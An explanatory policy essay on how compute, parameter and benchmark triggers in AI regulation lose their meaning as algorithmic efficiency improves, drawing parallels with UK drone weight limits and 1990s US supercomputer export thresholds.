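# How AI regulatory triggers go out of date, and how rules can be kept current

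## What a regulatory trigger is and how it goes out of date

Several governments now regulate the developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and many of their rules apply to only a few of those developers. A rule's regulatory trigger is the condition that decides whether a legal duty applies to a model, product or company. In AI law, the trigger is usually a number, and a developer whose model passes it may have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangers or protect it against theft. Because the technology keeps changing after lawmakers set the number, a trigger that picked out the right models when the law passed may pick out the wrong ones a few years or even a few months later.

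Triggers of this kind are much older than AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a fixed value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. American workplace-safety rules exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs, and the Federal Reserve supervises banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets. Without such thresholds, small firms would have to do the same paperwork as large ones, and inspectors would have to watch every firm. The drawback is that scrutiny increases abruptly at the threshold while risk rises gradually, so a bank with $249 billion in assets gets less scrutiny than one with $250 billion even though it is about as risky.

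Rules for small drones show how a threshold like this goes out of date. Until the end of 2025, a person in the United Kingdom had to pass an online theory test before flying a drone of 250 grams or more outdoors, but could fly a lighter one without it. Other countries had set thresholds at the same weight, and manufacturers knew about them. In October 2019 the drone maker DJI announced the Mavic Mini, a folding drone with a video camera that weighed 249 grams. Aviation Week's *Lightweight DJI Drone Below Registration Threshold* described it as highly capable. The *Review of UK Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Regulations* (2025), by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), said that 250 grams "may have been appropriate in the past" but that many highly capable drones now weigh less. It recommended a threshold of 100 grams, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The CAA's *Regulator calls on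 new and existing drone users to learn new rules* put the number of flyers affected at up to 500,000. In the United States, the threshold for registering recreational drones is 250 grams, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Section 2. Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS)*.

The CAA was concerned about the harm a drone could do, and it used weight as a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in law for something harder to measure. The old British rules also exempted "toy" drones. That category was closer to the CAA's concern, but users and police found it hard to tell what counted as a toy. The CAA replaced the word with a weight, although about three-quarters of the people who answered its consultation objected.

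The European Union's AI Act has a trigger of the same form. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. Lawmakers used the number of operations as a proxy for the danger they wanted to regulate.

### What the count measures

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, software feeds data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, not the number performed per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with a single chip. An Nvidia A100 running at its full rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^25 operations would take about a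 thousand such chips running for a year, and somewhat more in practice, since chips rarely run at full speed.

Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, describes two stages of training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In post-training, it learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good results. After training, the model uses further computation, called inference compute, each time it answers. Inference compute depends on how people run the model, not on how the developer made it.

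More training compute has tended to produce more capable models because it lowers pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A developer can lower this loss by using more parameters and more text. Both require more operations, because the parameters take part in the arithmetic for each piece of text. Researchers have found that loss falls along a regular curve as compute rises, and they call such regularities scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring wider ability because text includes computer programs and mathematical proofs, and a model that predicts the next line of a program well has usually learned a good deal about how programs work.

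This links compute to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk. Heim and Koessler stress that all three links are loose. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, at least for a while, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well their targets can defend themselves. Heim and Koessler still recommend using training compute, although they conclude that it is "only a very crude proxy for risk".

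### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Their case rests largely on how early and easily a regulator can learn a model's training compute. A developer can easily calculate the figure from the model's design or from hardware records. It can also estimate the figure before training begins, and has good reason to, since a large run can occupy tens of thousands of chips. Duties can therefore apply during training, such as a duty to guard the model against theft. Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and the number of users is unknown until after release.

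Outsiders can check the figure afterwards. Companies that rent out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that few firms make the chips, so authorities can detect large purchases and keep chips from particular buyers.

Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26. A threshold at either level therefore leaves out most university groups and start-ups without a separate exemption for small businesses. Lawmakers could have counted employees instead, as the injury-log rule does, but Bommasani and colleagues advise against it. Some leading AI developers have relatively few employees, while a giant company in another industry that is only trying out AI would fall under the rule. Parameters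 are as easy to count as operations, but the count is easier to distort. Some designs add parameters without adding much ability, and a developer can prune parameters from a finished model without necessarily making it less capable.

Heim and Koessler also argue that a trigger based on training compute is hard to evade. A developer can make a model do badly on a test while leaving its abilities intact, but cutting training compute makes the model weaker. This is true for a given design and training method, but better methods can produce an equally able model with less compute. They class better methods as natural progress, not evasion, which is fair to developers, but a regulator misses the dangerous model either way.

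Partly for such reasons, they would use a compute threshold only as an initial filter to select models for closer examination, and would base the required safeguards on that examination. Bommasani and colleagues reached much the same view the following year.

### Four ways a trigger ages

The most familiar problem is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that let developers reach a given ability with less training compute. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found on two benchmarks (standardised tests for models) that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 outperformed older ones with the same training compute. Estimates of the yearly reduction in compute needed range from threefold to sixtyfold, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, has a similar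 effect because the smaller model acquires much of the ability in a much shorter training run. A fixed compute threshold then becomes under-inclusive, meaning that it misses models the rule was meant to cover.

Anthropic's recent models suggest how far this has gone. A 2023 American executive order, since rescinded, set a threshold of 10^26 operations to capture future models, and by July 2024 no developer had officially reported reaching it. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, stayed below that threshold. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification from the company that the count includes post-training.

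Budgets also grow, which has the opposite effect. The compute behind notable models has risen about fourfold a year since 2010, on Heim and Koessler's figures, while the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled roughly every two years. Ordinary companies can then reach a threshold that only the richest laboratories once could, and the trigger becomes over-inclusive, meaning it catches models the rule was not meant for. In July 2024 perhaps a handful of models had passed 10^25 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Cheaper chips let more people build such models without making any one of them more dangerous, so the burden falls on smaller developers and on officials, who have more reports to read.

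It is therefore unclear whether a threshold should be raised or lowered. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it, so that it still corresponds to the same level of ability. But that progress also lets smaller developers reach that ability, and lowering the threshold would put the full set of duties on them. Heim and Koessler treat this as a dilemma. They add that a regulator has good reason to raise the threshold after learning that models above it are fairly harmless.

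A trigger can also fail because development moves to an activity that it does not count. A model can work through a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers, or generate hundreds of candidate answers from which a program selects the best. Both methods raise performance by using inference compute, the computation done when a model is used. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a capability that needs 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it uses heavy inference compute. None of the training-compute regimes that the paper surveys attaches a duty to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, but acknowledges that it is imperfect. One difficulty is that a user can decide after release how much inference compute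 to use, so a developer could not state the combined figure before training. Much of the appeal of counting training operations was that developers could state the figure in advance.

It is less clear whether post-training should count toward training compute. An explanatory recital in the EU's AI Act includes it. Heim and Koessler preferred to leave it out, although they say it can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. One reason they gave was that fine-tuning, then the usual form of post-training, generally took about 1% of the compute used for pretraining. That reason weakens as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near-doubling in the growth rate of its capabilities index to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason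 at length. The timing does not prove that this shift caused the speed-up, but the speed-up fits poorly with Heim and Koessler's expectation that any weakening of the link between training compute and risk would be gradual.

Triggers based directly on ability also go out of date. To avoid the problems above, a legislature might place a duty on any model that scores above a set mark on a test of, say, finding flaws in software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, so that the leading models all score close to the maximum. For example, suppose the pass mark is 60 out of 100 and two models reach it in the first year, both of them worth worrying about. If forty models score between 95 and 99 three years later, a regulator can no longer tell from the scores which of them could break into a bank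 and which can only do textbook exercises. Ho and colleagues combined many benchmarks into one statistical scale, which lets researchers compare models that haven't taken the same test. But if a statute names a single test, regulators can't use such a scale to apply the trigger until the statute is amended.

### How one line can err in both directions

Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10^26 training operations because models at the time need about that much training to plan and carry out a serious cyberattack. The four models below are invented.

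| Model | Year | Training operations | Can carry out the attack? | Above the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Birch | 1 | 2 × 10^25 | No | No |
| Cedar | 4 | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Dogwood | 4 | 3 × 10^26 | No | Yes |

In the first year, the line sorts the models correctly. By the fourth year, better methods have given Cedar the dangerous ability with a tenth of the compute Alder needed, so Cedar falls below the line. Dogwood, which generates video, falls above it because chips have become cheap enough for its mid-sized developer to afford a large training run. Bommasani and colleagues list as a known defect of compute lines that models for different kinds of material use vastly different amounts of training compute.

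Changing the threshold does not help here. A threshold of 10^25 would cover Cedar, but also Dogwood and any number of harmless models in between. A threshold of 10^27 would exempt Dogwood but still miss Cedar. Because the harmless model, Dogwood, used more compute than the dangerous one, no compute threshold can cover Cedar without also covering Dogwood. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advise lawmakers to provide for changing the metric as well as the threshold value.

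Lawmakers have tried several ways to keep rules current. Technology-neutral drafting defines a rule by conduct, purpose or effect and names no technology. For example, a ban on endangering aircraft applies whatever object the offender flies. Delegated updating lets an agency or technical body change a trigger without a new statute or treaty. An outcome-based standard sets a required result, such as that a drone must not injure a person it falls on, and lets the manufacturer choose how to achieve it.

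## How fast training compute and model size lose their meaning

In the invented example above, Cedar acquired a dangerous ability in year 4 with a tenth of the compute Alder had needed in year 1, so the compute required fell by a little more than half each year. Most of the recent estimates for real language models put the decline faster than that, and the rate determines how long a compute threshold in a statute stays useful.

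The arithmetic is simple. Let C0 be the training compute that an ability needs at the start, and let g be the yearly efficiency gain, the factor by which better methods divide that requirement each year. After t years the ability needs

C(t) = C0 / g^t

operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example with g = 3: if training a model took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022, it would take only about 1,000 in 2024.

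Suppose an ability needed 10^26 operations in late 2023, when the American executive order set its threshold at that number. The table shows how much compute the ability would need three years later at four rates of decline from the literature. The last column shows how many months a regulator gains by cutting the threshold tenfold, which is 12 / log10(g), where g is the factor by which the required compute falls each year.

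| Yearly gain g | Operations needed after three years | Time gained by a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 12 months |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could reach the ability by late 2026 with less than 10^25 operations, so a threshold at the European level would not cover the model either. The bottom row is hard to believe, because a single A100 chip at its full rated speed would perform 4.6 × 10^20 operations in under three weeks. A rate of 60 either cannot last three years or does not hold for every ability.

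### Where the estimates come from

Researchers first measured this kind of progress on image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated how much compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a well-known 2012 network. By 2019, the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year.

The standard estimate for language models is that training methods become three times as efficient each year. Anson Ho and other researchers published it in 2024, using hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the scaling law that relates a model's error in predicting text to its number of parameters and amount of training data. They assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and data, and that this effect grows exponentially over time. They then fitted the growth rates to the models' results.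 This approach wrongly assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in a given year. Ho acknowledges in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the resulting error could be large. One critic reckons the true rate of growth might be as much as nine times slower. The study also covered only pretraining and included no models after 2023.

Ho and a different group returned to the question in December 2025, using the combined benchmark scale described earlier, fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta had used one training recipe at four sizes, so the differences in score reflected compute alone. On average, the score rose by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute.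 Among the leading models of all developers, the score at a fixed amount of compute rose by 0.297 units a year. Together, these rates imply that the compute needed to reach a given score fell about sixfold a year, or exp(0.297 / 0.168).

The sixfold figure therefore depends on a slope taken from twelve models. The figure is 4 with the Llama 2 slope alone and 20 with the Llama 3.1 slope. Llama 3.1 gained less from extra compute, so the calculation attributes more of the industry's improvement to better methods. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no firm reason to drop it. Across the three generations, their confidence intervals range from 1 to 50.

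In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025), Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measured how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell between 2023 and 2025. Scher scored models on an index that averages ten benchmarks and, for each level on the index, tracked the least compute any model had yet used to reach it. That minimum fell by a weighted average of 57-fold a year across levels, which Scher rounds to 60. The median was 16-fold.

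The figures for individual levels ranged from about 2 to almost 30,000, and the level at a score of 45 shows how such numbers arise. The first model in the data to reach that score was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level using about a tenth of the compute, according to outside estimates. The gap arose because xAI had used a lot of compute, not because methods had improved tenfold in a week. When a critic objected to such outliers, Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama model. The average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

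A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba also suggests rapid efficiency gains. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to about a fortyfold reduction per year. Scher chose this pair partly because both models were unusually efficient for their time, so the comparison is better evidence of what the best developers can do than of the average pace.

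Scher's best guess, taking other studies into account, was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The critic thought the method overstated progress, because developers tune newer models to the benchmarks and because test questions leak into training data. But when both forecast how much the compute needed for one particular score would fall over the following year, the critic said about 13-fold and Scher said 20-fold. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI newsletter was 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) still found that sources disagreed by a factor of ten.

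### Why the figures run from 3 to 60

Much of the gap exists because the studies measure different things. The threefold figure is based on how well models predicted text, in a period when most of the effort went into pretraining. Scher's figure is based on scores on recent benchmarks, in a period when developers had also learned to train models to reason at length. It includes gains from post-training and better data, and it counts distilled models, which Ho and colleagues left out of their main estimate.

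Scher also separates two rates that other writers often merge. The first is how fast better methods would improve the best models if budgets stayed the same. The second is how fast others can match an ability with less compute once someone has reached it. This catch-up is probably faster, because followers know the ability is achievable and can train on the first model's outputs.

The catch-up rate is the one that matters for a legal threshold. A regulator who set a threshold because of a known dangerous ability needs to know how soon another developer could acquire that ability while staying below the threshold. The danger is the same whether that developer invented a method or copied one. Regulators therefore have reason to plan for rates above 6, even though the evidence for the higher figures is weaker.

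The data are also thin, because developers often keep their training compute secret. Ho notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with around a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, a fivefold efficiency gain each month would compound to 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold, in a year.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that g is the same for every amount of compute. Ho and colleagues also assumed this because they lacked the data to test it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence against it. The researchers trained small models while removing recent improvements one at a time, and found that most saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested made a modern small model only 7.9 times as efficient as the design that preceded today's. The 2024 study by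 Ho and colleagues implied a 22,000-fold gain over the whole period.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute this to improvements that save more compute in larger training runs. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. By extending such trends to the compute budgets of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, two changes supplied 88% of that gain: the move to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. These estimates extrapolate a long way, from experiments that stopped at about 10^18 operations to budgets of around 10^23.

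If they are right, methods improve more slowly for small training runs than the headline figures suggest, and a low threshold would go out of date more slowly than a high one. Growing budgets would also explain part of what looks like steady yearly progress. A rule that held budgets down might then slow the decline the formula predicts.

Ho is only partly persuaded, and thinks that better training data explain much of the progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, the later model should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Meanwhile, developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates that efficiency rises only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size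 stay fixed.

The value of g may also depend on the ability. All of these studies measure text prediction, image recognition or general benchmarks, and none estimates g for an ability such as designing a pathogen. A method that cuts the compute needed for school mathematics tenfold may barely reduce the compute needed for laboratory biology. The starting value C0 is also uncertain, because the first developer to reach an ability may have used far more compute than it needed, as xAI apparently did. Finally, the formula counts only training compute, so its result is misleading if a developer replaces training compute with inference compute.

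### How many models pass the thresholds

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed had passed 10^25 operations, up from a handful a year earlier. Kumar and Manning expect between 45 and 148 models to have passed 10^26 by the end of 2028. In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast about ten models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

These counts depend on outsiders' estimates of compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes a database of more than 3,700 models, last updated on 24 November 2026. When a developer publishes no figure, analysts estimate it from clues such as the model's size, the amount of training text and the chips the developer had. Scher found several entries that looked wrong. Early versions of the calculation gave a rate of about 200-fold a year because a few models, two of which Scher names, had mistaken figures. Most of the figures also leave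 out post-training. Scher believes that this omission is below 10% for the great majority of models, but Grok 4 is an exception. In the disclosure about its 2026 models, Anthropic said that public estimates of its compute had typically been too high.

An error of this kind matters most near a threshold, where a factor of two can decide whether a model exceeds it. The forecasts are therefore better evidence that the number of models above the threshold will grow many times over than of how many there will be in a given year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain had no technical means of verifying developers' self-reported figures either, though all three relied on them.

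### More ability without a larger training run

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned in January 2025 that nearly every major AI law assumed new abilities would come mainly from larger pretraining runs. OpenAI's releases that year bore out the warning. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5, released in August, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released in February, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

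GPT-5 was nevertheless much more capable than GPT-4.5, scoring 150.0 on Epoch AI's capabilities index against 137.2. That gain of almost 13 points took under six months, while the gain of about 11 points from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 took two years. A threshold set between the two models' training compute would have covered GPT-4.5 and exempted GPT-5.

The compute figures are estimates, though, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that GPT-5 "likely" used less compute. The order may also have been temporary, since Epoch AI expected in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably not repeat it. Even so, a regulator would have had the wrong model on its list until then.

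Post-training accounts for part of such gains. The Epoch AI newsletter cites an estimate that when models first began to reason at length, their scores on science and mathematics tests rose roughly as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have raised them. On some benchmarks, this was as large an advance as the transformer. The gain was probably smaller on tasks where long reasoning helps less.

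Inference compute can change a model's score without further training. On the index that Scher used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 41 when it answers directly and 50 when it reasons first, though the count of training operations is the same in both cases. The two Qwen models show the same trade-off between training and inference. The newer one was far cheaper to train, but it costs more to use because it writes much longer answers.

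Scher and the critic disagreed about how much this matters for safety. Scher argued that inference costs little compared with the budgets of people who might do serious harm, and cited a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. A regulator who accepts this argument should judge a model by what it can do with a lot of inference compute. The critic replied that costs matter for tasks that models can barely manage. If so, the most dangerous uses would need large clusters of chips, and *The Closing Window* points out that a government might already be monitoring those.

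Falling prices support Scher's side of the argument. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year for frontier models, and that better algorithms accounted for about a threefold fall each year. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A use that needs a large cluster today may run on a small one in a few years.

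Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, also weakens the link between training compute and capability. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the compute. Such reductions look so large partly because analysts usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model and leave out the compute used to train the larger one. A law that counts compute the same way will treat the smaller model as a minor project.

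However, distillation only spreads abilities that a larger model already has, so somebody must first train the larger model. A compute threshold can catch that first developer, and the regulator can then learn what the ability is and perhaps prepare for its spread. The threshold will not catch developers who later distill the model. *Beyond Training* lists other ways to build on computation that somebody else has already done: fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts of one, or enlarging one.

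Distillation is harder to measure cleanly among recent models, because developers rarely say which models they distilled. A 2025 comparison shows the combined effect of all the newer methods. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, and does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The Epoch AI newsletter uses this and similar pairs to estimate a gain of two- to fivefold a year. That is at the low end of the published range, perhaps because the comparison relies on a single older test.

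### Parameters as a trigger

Some legal texts use a model's size as well as its training compute. The 2023 American order defined dangerous models partly as ones with at least "tens of billions" of parameters. The EU's AI Act uses a lower number to help decide whether a model is versatile enough for its general-purpose rules to apply. Its recital 98 indicates that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose.

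Model size has become ambiguous. Many recent models contain a large number of specialised parts, called experts, and send each piece of text through only a few of them. The parameters used on any one piece, called active parameters, are therefore much fewer than the total. Qwen3-30B-A3B, as its name indicates, has about 30 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active. Its total falls within the order's "tens of billions", but its active count is far below that. The order's word "contain" suggests that the total is the relevant number. But the active parameters determine most of the arithmetic, so two models with the same total can differ tenfold in the compute they need for the same text.

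The link between size and ability has also weakened quickly. On Epoch AI's index, Microsoft's phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scores 117. Google's PaLM, released two years earlier with 540 billion parameters, scores 115. Falcon-180B, released seven months before phi-3-mini, scores 111. The margins of error overlap, so phi-3-mini may not be the best of the three. But a trigger at tens of billions of parameters would cover the two large models and exempt phi-3-mini, which is about as capable.

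In 2024, Chaojun Xiao and colleagues proposed a general rule for this trend, the "densing law". They define a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number the model actually has. They found that the highest density among openly available models doubled about every three months. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly states that the smallest model able to solve a difficult technical problem halves in size every three months.

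If the number of parameters needed for an ability halves four times a year, it falls by a factor of 16. An ability that needs 40 billion parameters today would then need 2.5 billion in a year and about 160 million in two, well under the European number. The trend probably won't hold that far for every ability, since it comes from benchmarks that developers try hard to do well on. But even at a quarter of that speed, the requirement would halve each year, falling from 40 billion to 10 billion in two years. A parameter trigger also gives developers a reason to train a smaller model for longer, which can produce the same ability at a size the rule exempts.

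### Is a fixed threshold still worth having?

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the thresholds of the time shortsighted and likely to fail. Hooker mainly argues that the relation between compute and risk changes too quickly for any fixed threshold to stay useful. Better data and post-training let small models overtake large ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker adds that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The laws also don't fully specify how to count operations, so developers can arrange their training to stay under the limit.

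The examples of small models are weaker evidence than they seem. They compare models by parameter count, but a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than its size suggests. They also compare newer models with older, often inefficient ones. Hooker correctly observes that models far below the thresholds produce biased text and leak private data, but governments set the thresholds mainly with rarer and more severe harms in mind.

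Defenders of thresholds concede many of the other criticisms. *Beyond Training* surveys the debate and concludes that training compute remains useful for a first screening but cannot be the whole regulatory system. Heim and Koessler's proposal, described earlier, also used compute as a first filter. Such a filter only has to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not predict which abilities will appear at 10^26 operations. It can do this as long as models trained with more compute tend to be more capable than others from the same period. The Llama results support this assumption, since scores rose steadily with compute within each generation. But GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 show that the pattern can fail even between two models released by one company in the same year.

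This reply is convincing about harmless models above the threshold. If crossing it leads only to an examination, a wrongly selected developer loses just some time and money. The reply is much less convincing about dangerous models below the threshold, because a regulator that uses compute to decide what to examine will never examine them. The evidence above suggests that the number of such models grows each year the threshold stays fixed. Regulators who use compute as a first filter therefore need either to lower the threshold over time or to have a second way of selecting models, such as a power to examine any model that shows a worrying ability.

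Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically, set at a percentile of the models released each year, together with an index that combines several measures of risk. A relative threshold would keep the regulator's workload manageable. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture only about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But as long as training budgets grow, a relative threshold rises, while the compute needed for any given dangerous ability falls. A model with an ability that alarmed officials three years earlier would therefore be further below the relative threshold than below a fixed one. Hooker's index could compensate only if it gave heavy weight to models' abilities.

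## American export limits on computers and chips since the 1990s

Most AI laws with compute thresholds are too new to show how such triggers hold up over decades, but American export law has a much longer record. Since 1991 the Commerce Department has used a measure of computing speed to decide which machines need an export licence. Officials have raised the limit many times, replaced the formula behind it and, more recently, written new limits for AI chips. These rules are based on hardware speed rather than training compute, and are meant to keep rival states from using American hardware for weapons. But speed was used as a proxy for military danger, much as training compute is now used as a proxy for the dangers of AI, and it went out of date for similar reasons.

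### Millions of theoretical operations

The old measure was composite theoretical performance, counted in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Manufacturers calculated it from a machine's design, without running a program. The formula took the number of operations each processor could perform per second, adjusted it for word length, and combined the results for all the processors. Word length is the number of binary digits (bits) in the numbers being processed. A 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds.

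The limit depended on the destination. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, and exports to countries such as Iran and Libya were practically forbidden. China, Russia, India and 47 other countries made up tier 3. Exporters could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers there without a licence, but the limit for military buyers was 2,000 MTOPS. The table shows the civilian limit for tier 3, which also applied to military buyers from August 2000.

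| Date of change | Limit for tier 3 | Months until the next change |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 42 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 7 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 5 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 12 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 51 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (new formula) | |

*Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the first of these limits had a weak basis. Officials had relied on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control and that those of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. GAO found no empirical evidence in the study for either conclusion. The study was also supposed to assess what countries such as China could do with the machines, but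 it did not. Officials could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS as the limit for military buyers. The new limits cut the number of computer export licences from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

Unlicensed computers then reached China and Russia, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress responded with a bill that would have required written approval for every sale of a computer rated at 2,000 MTOPS or more to a country of concern, according to Diamond's *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers*. The milder law it passed in November 1997 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and the sale needed a licence if another department objected within ten days.

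The same law slowed changes to the limits. Before raising one, the president had to send Congress a report on whether other countries sold comparable machines, what military uses the machines had, and how those uses would affect national security. The higher notification level could take effect only 180 days after the report.

### The desktop supercomputer

Apple introduced the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, at the end of August 1999. Apple's co-founder Steve Jobs announced that the American government classed it as a supercomputer and barred the company from exporting it to more than 50 countries. Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* describes how Apple then ran a television advertisement showing the computer surrounded by tanks. In October, Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* (1999) reported that Apple would have to lobby the president, who would then have to persuade the Senate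 that the definitions were out of date.

Jobs overstated the legal position. Even a year later, the fastest mass-market processors reached only 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so the G4 was well below the civilian licence limit. It did exceed the 2,000 MTOPS notification level, so Apple could sell one to a civilian in China only if it gave notice and no department objected within ten days. That was a minor delay for a supercomputer maker with a few dozen customers but a serious obstacle for a company selling desktop computers through shops.

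The episode lasted about four months, according to TechJunkie, and the waiting period probably caused it. President Clinton had sent Congress a report on higher limits on 27 July 1999, before Apple announced the G4. Counting 180 days from that date gives 23 January 2000, which fits Freethink's statement that the limit rose that month. The executive branch had noticed in time that the limit was too low, but the statute kept it in force. Congress later shortened the wait. *High Performance Computer Export* records that the next report, sent on 19 January 2001, took effect after 60 days.

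### Clusters of ordinary computers

The government could deal with the G4 by raising the limit, because it was a single machine whose speed the formula measured fairly well, but a higher limit could not stop buyers from linking many permitted machines together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system ineffective for this reason. The limit for tier 3 countries was then 28,000 MTOPS, but engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000. One cluster was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. Linking the machines added only 10 to 30% to their cost, and the necessary software was widely available.

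Clusters were harder to operate than to build, and some problems do not divide into parts that separate machines can solve at the same time. A limit on individual computers could still work for military uses that involve such problems. The figure of 70,000 was also uncertain, since GAO itself warned that MTOPS gave inaccurate results for clusters. But because the limit applied to each machine, any limit that allowed exports of ordinary computers could not have stopped a buyer from linking them.

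MTOPS had also become unreliable for single machines. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and did not account for how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. At a meeting in December 1997, experts from government, industry and academia found that actual performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. They still considered MTOPS adequate for a single processor, but recommended re-examining any measure every two years. By 2000, government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS needed replacing.

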